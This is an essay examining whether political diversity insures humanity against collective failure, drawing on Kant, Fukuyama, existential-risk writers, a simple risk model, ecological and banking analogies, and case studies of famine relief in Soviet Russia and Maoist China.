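# Political diversity as insurance against collective failure

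## What the claim says

Some writers on politics hold that humanity is safer with several political systems than with one, because a flaw in one system need not bring down the others. They see this diversity as a form of insurance. A saver who puts everything into one company loses everything if it fails, while one who holds shares in many loses less. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns against putting humanity's eggs in "a single political basket". The International Relations scholar Barry Buzan (2026), in *We Will Need to Be Lucky*, hopes that people will come to value a diversity of civilizations as they value a diversity of species, for its strength and resilience. The question belongs to political philosophy and history, and more recently to the study of catastrophes that could end civilization or permanently spoil its future.

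The strongest version of the claim rests on our ignorance about which institutions will cope best with future conditions, and does not require all political systems to be equally good. Every system has faults that the people who run it are badly placed to notice. Someone who feels sure that liberal democracy is the best system available could be wrong, as could someone who feels the same about one-party rule, and if the whole world had adopted the mistaken system, every society would share the mistake. Even a convinced partisan therefore has a reason to want other systems to exist as a hedge, since they are likely to hold up if the preferred one fails. Societies with other systems might survive a breakdown and help the rest recover. They might also try things from which the rest could learn, or put pressure on a neighbour that has gone wrong without noticing. The drawback is that some people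 go on living under worse governments than they need to.

### Three kinds of collective failure

A collective failure ruins the prospects of humanity as a whole. Individual societies fail fairly often without having that effect. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for example, daily life in Brazil or Indonesia went on much as before. Collective failure can happen in three quite different ways.

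In a shared failure, every society breaks down, either because all have the same flaw or because the same shock hits them all. Suppose every government punished local officials who reported bad news. A new and deadly disease could then spread for months before any national government learned of it, and no country would be better placed than the others to respond.

Ruin by one is a collective failure that a single state or group causes, deliberately or accidentally. For example, a nuclear-armed state might mistake a radar fault for an attack and launch its missiles, and the smoke from the burning cities might destroy harvests on every continent. People in other states could starve even if their own institutions were excellent.

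A permanent error, or lock-in, is a bad political order that covers the whole world and cannot be undone. An example would be a world government that divides people into hereditary castes and controls every school and police force. It could keep people fed and trains running, but there would be no foreign country to shelter dissidents or show that people can live differently.

Political diversity helps against shared failure if some societies lack the flaw that causes it. It also helps against permanent error, because people outside the society that made the error can still object. It does not protect against a disaster that one society could bring on everyone, and it may make such a disaster more likely, since a world with many independent governments has more actors who could cause it.

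### How many models, and how many states

Defenders of diversity often fail to distinguish the number of political models in the world from the number of independent states. A political model is a type of political order, meaning a set of institutions plus the ideas that justify them. Several states can share one. France has a president and Japan has an emperor, but both are liberal democracies. Convergence is the movement of most states towards one political model, and it can be complete without any two states merging.

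Political models are harder to count than states, because the number depends on whether one counts official justifications or working institutions. Anyone who claims that the world has one model, or ten, has to state which they are counting. The political theorist William Galston, in *On the reemergence of political pluralism*, describes how the range of legitimate governments shrank in the twentieth century. Around the time of the First World War, people still accepted empires, monarchies and aristocracies as legitimate, and fascism and communism soon attracted leading thinkers as well. After 1945, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights made the will of the people, expressed in genuine periodic elections, the basis of government authority. Even North Korea calls itself a democratic people's republic. Official justifications therefore converged decades ago, but the regimes that call themselves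 democratic include some whose institutions have almost nothing in common.

The two questions give four possible arrangements. Many states with many models is roughly the present world. Buzan expects the world to move further in this direction, toward a "deep pluralism" in which wealth, power and cultural authority are spread across several centres, none of them able or perhaps even willing to dominate the others. Immanuel Kant hoped for many states with one model. One state with many models would be a federal world government that let its provinces organize themselves differently. In the Cato Institute essay, Somin doubts that this would last, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. On a smaller scale, Robert Nozick imagined a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974)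 within which people could found, join and leave communities of any kind. One state with one model is the "universal and homogeneous state" of Alexandre Kojève, the Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s.

| Arrangement | If a political model has a hidden flaw | If a government turns oppressive |
|---|---|---|
| Many states, many models | Only the states that share the model have the flaw | Its people can flee to a different order, or copy one |
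| Many states, one model | Every state has the flaw | Its people can flee to a neighbour where the same model still works |
| One state, many models inside it | Some provinces have the flaw | Provinces can resist, but without help from outside |
| One state, one model | Everyone lives with the flaw | Nobody has anywhere to go |

### Kant: one constitution, many states

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) shows most clearly why the two questions need separate answers. He wanted every state to have the same kind of constitution, which he called republican. Its citizens are free as human beings, subject to one common body of law and equal before it, and the executive is separate from the legislature. He thought such states would tend towards peace because citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, since they do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and inherit the debt. A ruler who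 owns the state can go to war "as on a pleasure party", because he gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties.

Kant's one constitution required states to be uniform in how power is used, but not in who holds it (one person, a few or everybody). A monarch could govern in a republican spirit, and he thought that Frederick II of Prussia had at least professed to. Kant counted direct democracy as a form of despotism, since the majority both makes the law and applies it against those who disagree.

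Kant's position on the number of states was a little uneasy. He argued that peoples should form a league to end war, and that the league should have no power to make law for its members. He reasoned that a state of many nations would turn them into a single nation, when the problem was to secure the rights of separate ones. Yet a few pages later he conceded that reason points to a world republic, that states reject in practice what is "correct in theory", and that a league is the substitute. He objected much more firmly to a universal monarchy. In a supplement to *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that laws lose force as the territory under them grows, and that a single power that had swallowed the rest would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a peace that rests on a balance among vigorous competitors to the peace of despotism, which he called the "graveyard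 of freedom". Political scientists would now call his league a polycentric order, one with many centres of decision that act independently under some common rules.

Kant thought even the republican constitution should spread without force. He held that no state may interfere violently in the government of another, and that a people that has brought evils on itself through lawlessness is useful to others as a warning. He expected one powerful and enlightened republic to form a core that other states would choose to join.

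Kant's league of separate republics provides only part of the protection that the insurance claim attributes to political diversity. Keeping states separate guards against a single ruler imposing a permanent error on everyone. It does not guard against a defect in the republican constitution itself, since every member of the league would share it. Kant would not have seen this as a gamble, because he derived the republican constitution from the concept of law rather than choosing it as the best performer so far. Anyone who thinks political models are more like hypotheses than theorems will find his confidence hard to share, and that difference accounts for much of the disagreement over the insurance claim.

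### From Montesquieu to the long-term future

Kant was drawing on an older argument about the benefits of division. Montesquieu had traced Europe's liberty to a geography that kept its states to a moderate size. David Hume argued that small neighbouring states help knowledge grow by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). Reputation can overawe people as much as a king can, but jealous neighbours do not readily adopt one another's opinions. According to the study *David Hume, Sceptical European*, he thought of Europe as a larger copy of ancient Greece.

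None of this is a claim about survival. Hume came nearest to the logic of insurance in another essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, where he observed that a people with many manufactures is "less precarious" than one with a single great industry, because every trade has its bad years. But he was writing about a single country's economy. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), extended the praise of variety to "experiments in living", again for the sake of progress.

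The eighteenth-century authors wanted political variety because it made societies better. Their successors want it more urgently because people can now ruin the whole world, and humanity might not recover from a single mistake. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written widely on the risk of human extinction, introduced the word singleton for a world with a single highest decision-making power, such as a government or an alliance. A singleton could stop wars and arms races, and for the same reason there might be nobody to stop a bad one. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues for keeping the world morally exploratory, with a variety of cultures and political arrangements, until people have better grounds for choosing among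 them. Somin's essay adds that nobody could emigrate from a world government, and that it might become a tyranny without rivals.

### The rival view: Fukuyama

If one political model is the best that people can devise, keeping the others as a hedge looks like a waste. Francis Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, gave the best-known version of the view that there is such a model. As communism weakened, he proposed that the world might be seeing the end point of humanity's ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as the "final form of human government". He thought liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas. He did not predict that events would stop or that capitalism and socialism would converge. He expanded the argument in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), and a few years later told the philosopher John Gray that he still saw no alternative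 to capitalist democracy with elections and party systems.

The prediction rests on a theory of what people want, which Fukuyama took from Kojève's reading of Hegel and set out again in the summer of 2026 in a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. The theory holds that human beings fight for recognition of their dignity as well as for goods. A master who wins such a fight gains only the respect of a slave, whom he does not regard as fully human, so neither is satisfied. The French Revolution offered a way out with the principle that all recognize each other as equals. Communist states could provide jobs and health care, but they denied their citizens any share in governing, and in Fukuyama's view people resented that most. Since the need for recognition is universal, the order that meets it best ought to be universal too. On this view, the remaining systems have simply yet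 to adopt that order, and they have little worth as insurance.

Fukuyama has since become less certain. In *The man who declared the ‘end of history’ fears for democracy’s future*, on the History News Network, he admitted that twenty-five years earlier he had had no theory of how democracies go backward. He told Mounk that one argument of his book, that countries which grow rich and educated will come to demand democracy, was simply "disproven". China passed that level of income years ago without any visible demand for democracy. He still doubts that countries outside a Confucian cultural area could copy the Chinese system. But he stresses that his original title ended in a question mark, and he would concede defeat if in a generation or two China led the world and the United States had decayed into disorder. The objection he takes most seriously is that liberal democracy may have contradictions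 of its own that it cannot resolve.

In the same conversation he separated such internal contradictions from outside threats, like pandemics, invasions or global warming, which may be beyond any regime's ability to handle. These outside threats could give the insurance claim its strongest support. A system can satisfy the wish for equal respect and still handle an epidemic badly, and the theory of recognition doesn't settle the factual question of whether differently governed countries would handle it differently.

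Two of his recent remarks have opposite implications for the value of political variety. He told Prospect, a British magazine, that the end of history may turn out to be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which generations who have never lived under a dictatorship, as in Poland, lose their attachment to liberalism, try something else, and return once they learn how bad it is. If he is right, bad systems have some use as lessons, though he does not suggest that anyone should preserve them for that purpose. In November 2026 he told Shikha Dalmia (2026), in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, that he worried pessimism about democracy could be self-fulfilling, because people who do not believe in its future will not vote or defend its institutions. Unlike an investor's shares, which do not lose value because the investor also owns bonds, a political system might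 well suffer if its own citizens came to regard it as one bet among several.

### What the claim needs

Political variety works as insurance only if systems fail separately. The correlation of failures is the degree to which societies fail in the same circumstances rather than one at a time, and different constitutions do not guarantee that it is low. Buzan points out that today's rival blocs have all adopted some kind of capitalism and trade far more with each other than the blocs of the first Cold War did, so a financial crisis could spread between a democracy and a dictatorship despite their political differences. They also share one atmosphere, so a change in climate could harm both.

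Survivors must also be able to help the others, or at least to continue civilization by themselves. A small country that survives a general collapse may lack the farmland, industry or knowledge to do more than feed its own people, and a large one may prefer to conquer its weakened neighbours. Somin mentions more hopeful cases, in which millions of people escaped bad governments by moving to the United States, Canada or Australia. Those countries served as refuges because they were rich and, at the time, willing to take people in.

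Finally, the variety must not itself create the danger. Kant thought that states without republican constitutions would keep starting wars. Buzan considers a major war unlikely under deep pluralism, since no power would be trying to rule the world, but he expects a long cold war with dangerous borders in places such as Ukraine and Taiwan, where a miscalculation could start a war nobody intended. He also fears that self-absorbed powers would neglect climate change and other common problems. Somin replies, in the Cato Institute essay, that a handful of large powers can solve such problems by agreement, and he cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. But that treaty required governments to give up certain chemicals, which is much easier than giving up weapons or an advantage over a rival whose system they fear.

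## A simple model of shared failure and ruin by one state

A short formula can express the risk of shared failure and the risk of ruin by one state on the same scale. It is far too simple to forecast anything, but it shows which assumptions the insurance claim depends on.

Let m be the number of political models in the world, and p the chance that any given model has a fatal flaw, meaning a flaw that eventually brings down every society living under it. Let s be the number of states able to ruin everyone, and q the chance that any given one does so, by intent or by accident, over some period such as a century. Suppose for now that these events are independent, and that one sound political model is enough for humanity to recover.

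Humanity comes through if two things both happen. First, none of the dangerous states causes a disaster. Each one avoids it with probability 1 − q, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − q)^s. Second, at least one political model is sound. The chance that every one has a fatal flaw is p^m, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − p^m. Multiplying the two gives the chance of coming through, and the risk of collective failure is whatever remains:

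R = 1 − (1 − q)^s × (1 − p^m)

The figures below use p = 0.10 and either q = 0.01 or q = 0.02. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q. Nine is the number of states that now have nuclear weapons.

| Arrangement | Risk if q = 1% | Risk if q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine states, one political model | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| Nine states, three political models | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| One state, one political model | 10.9% | 11.8% |
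| One state, three political models inside it | 1.1% | 2.1% |

In the top row of the column for q = 1%, about 10 points of the risk come from the chance that the single political model is flawed, and most of the rest comes from the nine separate chances of a disaster. With three political models, all three would have to be flawed, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The risk falls to 8.7%, nearly all of it from the nine states. Most of the reduction comes from the second political model, which alone brings the risk down to 9.6%. The third takes off another 0.8 of a point, and a fourth less than 0.1. On these assumptions there is a good case for having a few different political orders, but hardly any for having dozens.

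Merging the nine states into one, while keeping a single political model, removes eight of the nine chances of ruin by one state but leaves the risk from the model's flaw unchanged. If q is 1%, the total risk is 10.9%, which is higher than with nine states and three political models. If q is 2%, the single state is safer. The two arrangements are equally risky when q is about 1.3%. Which one is safer depends on how q compares with p, but no one can estimate the chance that a nuclear-armed state destroys civilization closely enough to tell 1% from 1.3%, so we can't use the formula to choose between a varied world and a united one.

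The number s counts only states that could ruin everyone, so a harmless country such as Switzerland, with its frequent referendums, adds political variety without adding to s. If every political model needed a dangerous state of its own, the risk would fall from 10.9% with one model to 3.0% with two, then rise to 3.1% with three and 8.6% with nine.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a flaw makes a society more dangerous before killing it. If a state with a flawed political model has a 5% chance of ruining everyone, compared with 1% for the others, the risk for nine states divided evenly among three political models rises from 8.7% to 11.9%. The risk for nine states with one political model stays at 17.8%, because a flaw they all share is already fatal. Variety still reduces the risk, but by about a third less than before.

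### Why the lowest figure is suspect

A single world state with three political models among its provinces has by far the lowest risk, 1.1%, as long as it keeps all three. But its government could abolish that variety, and Somin's doubts about federations suggest that it might. If there is an even chance that it imposes one political model on everybody, the risk rises to 6.0%.

The calculation also gives the world government the same q as each of nine rivals. Its true q could be lower, because it would have no foreign enemy to fear and no radar warnings of foreign attack to misread. It could also be higher, because no other state could deter or warn it, and factions might fight a civil war for control of the only government. A defender of world government can fairly reply that its q would have to reach about 8.6% before it became as risky as nine states with three political models.

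That reply leaves out permanent error. The formula has no term for it, so a stable world tyranny that kept its population alive would count as a success. A world government would lose its advantage over separate states if it had roughly an 8% chance of becoming such a tyranny and they had none.

### Shocks and flaws that all societies share

Some disasters would overwhelm every society regardless of how it governs itself, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Let c be the chance of such a common shock. Humanity now has to escape that as well, so the formula gains another factor:

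R = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)^s × (1 − p^m)

The last two factors cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed 1 − c, and R cannot be less than c. With c at 2%, nine states with three political models have a risk of 10.6%, and an unlimited number of political models would lower it only to 10.5%. One state with three political models has a risk of 3.1%, most of it from the shock.

A flaw common to all political models has the same effect. Suppose each model still has a 10% chance of failing, but 2 percentage points of that come from a shared flaw, perhaps dependence on the same financial system. The chance that three models all fail is then about 2.1%, twenty times the 0.1% chance if their failures were independent. Even a modest correlation between failures can remove most of the protection that diversity is supposed to provide.

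Whether a danger belongs in c or in p depends on how differently governments would handle it. An epidemic that no government could stop belongs in c, but one that only some governments would contain belongs in p, and variety among governments is then worth having.

### Insurance in ecosystems

Ecologists have studied a very similar question for decades, and defenders of political diversity often borrow from them. Their insurance hypothesis holds that an ecosystem with many species keeps functioning because some species will carry on when others fail. In the mathematical version, each species' growth is a random quantity that varies with conditions such as rainfall. As the number of species increases, total growth may vary less over time, since a bad year for one species may be a good year for another. Its average may also rise, if whichever species suits the current conditions takes over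 space from the rest. Both benefits depend on how differently the species respond to the same conditions, and both level off as the number of species grows, much as the third and fourth political models add little in the formula.

If m species have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times the variance of a single species. The average of ten species that fluctuate independently has 10% of the variance of one species. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 55%, and adding more species can't bring it below 50%. The correlation sets a floor, as the common shock does in the formula for states.

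Experiments give this theory fair support. In laboratory communities of microbes, biologists found that copies of a community gave more similar results when they contained more species that did the same job. In European grassland plots, mixtures of plants grew more steadily than single species, partly because the species' growth rose and fell at different times, although the researchers saw no sign that better-suited species were taking over and raising the average, as the theory allows. In an 18-year grassland experiment, *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places* attributed 19% of the net benefit of biodiversity to insurance effects, mostly from changes over time, and the rest to other effects.

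### Only different responses count

Elmqvist and colleagues (2003) argued in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* that protection depends on response diversity, the range of ways in which species that do the same job react to a change in their environment. A large number of species therefore does not guarantee protection. Ten species of grass that all die in a drought protect a pasture no better than one such species, while a single species that survives may be enough, even if it grows poorly in ordinary years.

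Walker, Crépin and colleagues extended the idea to human societies in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. On coral reefs, small territorial fish and sea urchins keep algae down, and so do schools of larger fish that roam widely. When a storm kills the animals that stay in one place, the roaming fish keep eating the algae. International trade can similarly help a country whose harvest fails, provided its suppliers are independent of one another.

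They also describe what they call false response diversity. Families in a fishing village may protect themselves against a poor catch by selling and repairing gear or by finding other trade networks. But those livelihoods all depend on fish, so when the stock collapses, the whole village loses its income at once.

For the insurance claim, m therefore has to count different responses to a danger, and it may be different for every danger. A monarchy and a republic that buy their grain from the same exporter have the same response to a failed harvest, despite their different constitutions. Walker and colleagues give the example of eastern Africa, where many countries depend heavily on wheat from Russia and Ukraine. Governments there differ a good deal, but those differences did not give any of them another supplier when Russia attacked Ukraine. Two democracies with different health systems,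 on the other hand, may respond quite differently to an epidemic. Counting constitutions could therefore make m too high or too low. A later section looks at how alike today's political systems are.

In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems stable, hardening a system against one class of disturbance makes it more fragile to others. Walker and colleagues think similar trade-offs occur in societies and the ecosystems they use. If governments are subject to them too, no constitution can handle every kind of disturbance well, and a country that copes well with sudden emergencies may handle slow decline badly. That would be a reason to expect different political models to fail in different circumstances, which gives the insurance claim some support. This is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that the engineering result holds for constitutions.

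Walker and colleagues also stress that response diversity is neither good nor bad in itself, because it can help preserve an undesirable state of affairs. For example, a dictatorship that can respond to protests with censorship, bribery or force has plenty of response diversity.

### Banks that are safe one by one

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, individual banks spread their investments to protect themselves. But many of them used similar models to manage risk, so they responded in the same way, and the banking sector became less diverse even as each bank became more diverse. Walker and colleagues use this to illustrate how variety at a small scale can reduce variety at a larger one.

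In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale and colleagues model banks that each divide their money among several assets and fail if their losses exceed a threshold. When large losses are not too common, a bank that wants to minimize its own chance of failure should spread its money evenly. If all banks do that, they hold the same portfolio and fail together. The social cost of failures may rise faster than the number of banks that fail, because healthy banks can take over the business of one failed bank but not of twenty. In that case, society may do better if the banks hold different assets, even though each bank is then more likely to fail.

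Suppose the losses on two assets are the rolls of two separate dice, and a bank fails if its loss is 5 or more. If one bank holds only the first asset and another holds only the second, each has a one in three chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is one in nine. Now suppose each bank puts half its money into each asset, so that its loss is the average of the two dice. The average is at least 5 when the total is at least 10, which happens in six of the 36 possible rolls. Each bank's chance of failing drops to one in six, but the banks now always fail together, so the chance of losing both rises from 11% to 17%.

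Governments face a similar choice when they copy one another's institutions. If every country adopts the best central bank rules, disease control agency and emergency laws it can find abroad, each may well be safer than before. But the countries will also be more alike, and a mistake that all the experts made would be repeated in every country. This can happen even if each country is quite varied inside, with several parties, a federal structure and a mixed economy, because its neighbours may be varied in exactly the same way. In the dice example, copying halved each bank's own risk but raised the chance of losing both by half. Whether copying is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose everything than to lose one part, and for the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity the difference is enormous.

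### A simulation of cultures under shock

*A Simulation of the Resilience of Cultural Diversity* (Ulloa and Kacperski, 2020) models societies directly, which brings it closer to politics than the work on ecosystems and banks. Its virtual people live on a grid, and each has five cultural features, such as taste in music, with fifteen possible values for each. Neighbours who are already similar are more likely to copy each other, and institutions hold their members to existing traits. After a million steps, these societies had formed an average of about 6 to 45 cultural groups, depending on the settings. For each setting, the researchers also built a matching society with a single culture. They then subjected all the societies to nine types of event, including mass death, foreign settlement, the destruction of institutions and the forced conversion of institutions to foreign traits.

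Diverse societies generally kept more of their original character than single-culture societies did. When the researchers destroyed 20% of institutions in a concentrated area, single-culture societies were only around 15% similar to their former selves. Diverse societies stayed above 50% even when every institution was gone. Forced conversion of institutions did the most harm to both types. Partly converting many institutions did more harm than completely converting a few, probably because intact neighbouring institutions can help preserve a culture.

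But the results were the opposite for mass death, the event closest to a catastrophe. Both types of society recovered well until at least 80% of the population had died, and after smaller disasters the single-culture societies returned exactly to their previous state while the diverse ones changed somewhat. Part of the reason is that neighbouring groups with different cultures keep influencing each other even without a disaster, which cannot happen where everyone has the same culture.

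Ulloa and Kacperski measured resilience in their simulation by comparing the map of cultures just before each event with the map 100,000 steps later, and scoring how similar the groups were in size, position and content. The score does not measure deaths, welfare or the survival of a state. A cruel society would score perfectly if it persisted unchanged, and would lose points if it abandoned slavery after a war. The simulation also does not include governments that might attack one another. The researchers urge caution in applying the results, and note that they could not vary the number of groups without also changing other settings, such as the size of the grid. The simulation is some evidence that a mixture of cultures is hard to erase, which is more relevant to permanent error than to extinction.

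### How far states resemble species and banks

Ecologists can measure how often species fail together because they can compare many plots over many years. Humanity has had no comparable series of worldwide failures from which to estimate p or c. Ecologists also usually care about a total, such as the weight of plants in a field, which falls a little whenever one species does badly, whereas the insurance claim concerns whether anyone is left who can rebuild. When a grass dies out, its neighbours can spread into the gap without help, but a society that survives a catastrophe may be unable or unwilling to restore the others. The formula counts a single survivor as enough, so it can make the political case look too easy.

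The comparison with species also leaves out a moral difference. Ecosystems often remain productive because some species succeed while others fail, and nobody need regard that as an injustice to the species that failed. Among people, it matters who fails. Walker and colleagues point out that variety in human responses can include options that exploit others, and that someone has to bear the burden of that variety. In politics, the people living under the flawed model bear it, while everyone else is insured. The question of whether this can be fair is most pressing when one political model is known to be worse than the others.

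Banks are in some ways a better comparison than species because, like governments, they are few, deliberately run and quick to imitate one another. Political variety can therefore shrink within a generation, and m depends partly on choices governments make in the hope of becoming safer. But the bank model leaves out the money banks owe one another, so one bank's failure there does not directly cause another's. A state's failure can bring down its neighbours through refugees, lost trade or war, which makes failures less independent than the formula assumes.

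Banks also have regulators, who can require the most similar banks to hold more capital if identical portfolios endanger the whole system. No existing authority can require states to differ from one another, and one strong enough to do so would be a singleton, with the dangers that brings.

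## How surviving systems have helped failed ones

The formula in the previous section leaves out how a surviving society would bring about a recovery. The surviving society could feed a failed one, help it rebuild, or carry on without it. For help to succeed, people abroad must learn of the failure, the failed society's government must let help in, enough must arrive in time, and the society must then recover enough to support itself. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, help would succeed about 41% of the time.

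Famines under communist governments are useful evidence about these steps because the Soviet and Chinese governments each accepted foreign food at one time and, at another, refused it or exported grain.

### American food in Soviet Russia, 1921–1923

War, revolution and civil war had taken millions of men and horses from Russian farms, and the Bolsheviks had seized grain to feed their cities and army. Peasants responded by sowing less, and the cultivated area shrank by a third between 1919 and 1921, according to *American Relief and the Soviet Famine of 1921–1922* (Naumenko, Charnysh and Markevich, 2025). Then only about 7 millimetres of rain fell in the growing season of 1921, compared with the usual 108, and nearly 20 million people faced starvation. Estimates of the death toll range from three million to more than six million, the figure for 1921–23 in Patenaude and Ertz's *American Relief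 Administration in Soviet Russia*.

Lenin's government was reluctant to ask foreigners for help, but it allowed a committee of intellectuals and activists to organize famine relief, and the writer Maxim Gorky published an appeal on its behalf in July 1921. Herbert Hoover, the US secretary of commerce, responded with a public offer of help from the American Relief Administration (ARA), a private charity he headed that had already worked in seventeen countries. His offer made it hard for the government to keep denying how bad the famine was. In September the secret police accused the committee's members of counterrevolution and arrested most of them.

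By then the two sides had signed an agreement in Riga, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *ARA-Soviet Agreement* (1921). The ARA promised to feed up to a million children and sick people without regard to race, religion or politics, and to keep out of politics and trade. The Soviet authorities had to release all the Americans they were holding, pay for moving the food inland, and let the ARA's American staff travel freely and choose their own local staff. The food remained the ARA's property until the children ate it, and the ARA could stop work if the Soviets broke any of the conditions.

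Both governments had motives besides feeding people. Hoover privately hoped that Russians who had regained their strength would overthrow the Bolsheviks. Congress voted $20 million for corn and seed grain partly because American farmers had more than they could sell. The Bolsheviks hoped to take credit for the food and to gain legitimacy abroad from dealing with the Americans. The Hoover Institution's *America to the Starving People of Russia* recounts that they also feared the aid was a cover for undermining them. They had some reason to, since the ARA had supplied their enemies in the civil war two years earlier.

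At the peak, in July 1922, the American Relief Administration (ARA) fed 4.2 million children and 6.3 million adults, more than ten times the number in the original plan. Soviet critics complained that the rations were small, at 600 calories for a child and 1,200 for an adult, but the rations added about 30% to what an average peasant was eating at the height of the famine. Officials tried to keep the Americans out of Ukraine by claiming that it had a grain surplus, and ARA staff learned that the south was starving only when they went there to deliver parcels. When the secret police arrested many of the ARA's Russian employees, the ARA threatened to stop deliveries. The threat was credible because each district received about a month's food at a time, and it won the release of some employees and the return of supplies that officials had seized.

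Naumenko and colleagues compared provinces month by month. Local food stocks changed slowly before the August 1922 harvest, while the number of people eating ARA rations rose quickly, so a sudden improvement where feeding expanded was probably due to the relief. When the share of people receiving rations rose by 8 percentage points, peasants' average intake rose by 9%, and those with little or no land gained most. The researchers also estimate that the 43 provinces studied would have had 4.4 million fewer people in 1926 without the ARA. This figure is less certain, because it rests on a single comparison across provinces and some of the difference may come from migration.

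The relief worked best in provinces with more literate people and more universities. Around 200 Americans supervised some 120,000 Soviet citizens, who kept the records, inspected the kitchens and decided who would be fed. A society that had lost its clerks and teachers as well as its harvest would have been much harder to help.

### Canadian and Australian grain in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly, and the government forced peasants into huge communes. Estimates of deaths from the resulting famine range from 16.5 to 45 million. The trade figures below come from *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017).

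| Year | Net grain trade | Conditions in China |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.9 million tons exported | Last year before the Great Leap Forward |
| 1958 | 2.6 million tons exported | Communes replace smaller cooperatives |
| 1959 | 4.1 million tons exported | Grain output falls by 15% |
| 1960 | 2.8 million tons exported | Death rate reaches 25 per thousand, about double that of 1958 |
| 1961 | 4.4 million tons imported | Output is still about 30% below that of 1958 |

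According to the historian Chad Mitcham, China began small "test purchases" of Western grain in early 1958 but stopped them in the middle of that year as the Great Leap began. The leadership changed course only in late 1960, by which time it had quarrelled with the Soviet Union. *Feeding China after the Great Leap Famine* explains that it chose Canada and Australia as suppliers because both had had good harvests and their growing seasons alternate, so grain could arrive all year.

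Canada did not recognize Mao's government but was willing to sell it grain. According to Time, the Canadian government announced a cash sale of 28 million bushels for $60 million, and then a much larger deal for China to buy 233.4 million bushels of wheat and barley (roughly six million tons) over two and a half years for $362 million, partly on credit. Australia's government was more hostile to communist China and tried to agree on a common position with Canada. Qu and Xu (2017), writing in a Chinese history journal, argue that the difference between the two governments helped China get good terms by May 1961. China was better off with two independent suppliers than with one, although both were parliamentary democracies under the same queen.

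Canadian officials did not think their 1961 wheat sale to China was relieving a famine. Blacklock's Reporter's *Gov't Dismissed Epic Famine In 1961 Wheat Sale* quotes memos in which one official saw "nothing new in the present scarcity" and the finance department discounted the possibility of famine, even though the Chinese wanted the grain as early as possible. Trade can therefore succeed where charity would not, because the buyer knows what it needs and the seller only has to accept the price.

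It is hard to establish how much the imported grain did to end the famine. By the calorie figures Kasahara and Li use, 4.4 million tons could meet the full needs of about 23 million people for a year, or keep 54 million barely alive. But the worst year was 1960, before the large shipments came. As the famine ended, the government also took less grain from the villages, sent grain back to them, closed the communal kitchens and paid peasants for their work again. Imports must have made it easier to take less from the villages, but nobody has separated the effect of the imports from that of the other changes.

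### When governments export grain or refuse help

China's leaders increased exports in 1959 because they wanted foreign currency to buy machinery and repay Soviet loans. Kasahara and Li estimated the cost by comparing counties that grew mostly rice and soybeans, the main export crops, with counties that grew other things. If exports in 1959 had stayed at their 1957 level, excess deaths in 1960 would have been 12% lower. If the state had taken the same share of the harvest as in 1957, they would have been 60% lower. (The two effects overlap, so the percentages do not add up.)

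Foreign food could have saved many lives in 1959, but it would have left most of the causes of the famine in place. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. The state set each region's grain quota from its past harvests and did not lower it when the harvest failed, so some places starved while others had enough. The government was also badly informed, because local officials had competed to report enormous yields that would please Mao (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). These false reports would have made it hard for outsiders to learn of the failure.

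More than five million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, after the state forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. Stalin's government denied that there was a famine, stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban to look for food, and exported more than a million tons of grain in each of the two years. Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist who had walked through starving villages, described them in the Western press in March 1933, but Walter Duranty of the *New York Times* contradicted him. When Cardinal Theodor Innitzer, the archbishop of Vienna, appealed for relief that summer, Soviet officials insisted that none was needed. Gorky, by then an honoured supporter of Stalin, made no appeal for aid.

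The Bolsheviks accepted foreign famine relief in 1921 and refused it in 1932. In 1921 they had barely survived a civil war, faced peasant revolts and wanted recognition from abroad. By 1932 they were secure enough to do without foreign help. These are only two cases, but they suggest that foreign aid is easiest to deliver when a failing government is weak, and that a strong government can go on failing for much longer.

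### Whether help kept the regimes in power

The *New Republic*, an American magazine, suggested in 1922 that the American Relief Administration might have saved the Soviet regime from collapse. Naumenko and colleagues tested part of this claim by counting references to rebels, bandits and discontent in secret police reports. Receiving more food neither increased nor reduced unrest in a province. Comparing provinces cannot rule out an effect on the country as a whole, for instance if American food freed Soviet money for other uses. But the largest peasant revolt, in Tambov province, had its worst months before the first kitchens opened in the autumn of 1921, so the government had probably already survived its most dangerous period.

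If the relief did prolong Bolshevik rule, the deaths of 1932–33 count against it, and they may outnumber the lives it saved. But nobody knows what would have replaced the Bolsheviks, and refusing food would have killed peasants who had no say in the matter. Relief can keep people alive without fixing the flaw in the system that starved them. The Americans could insist on controlling their own kitchens, but they had no power over how the government would treat peasants once they left. They would have had even less power in China, because a country that buys grain does not have to admit inspectors.

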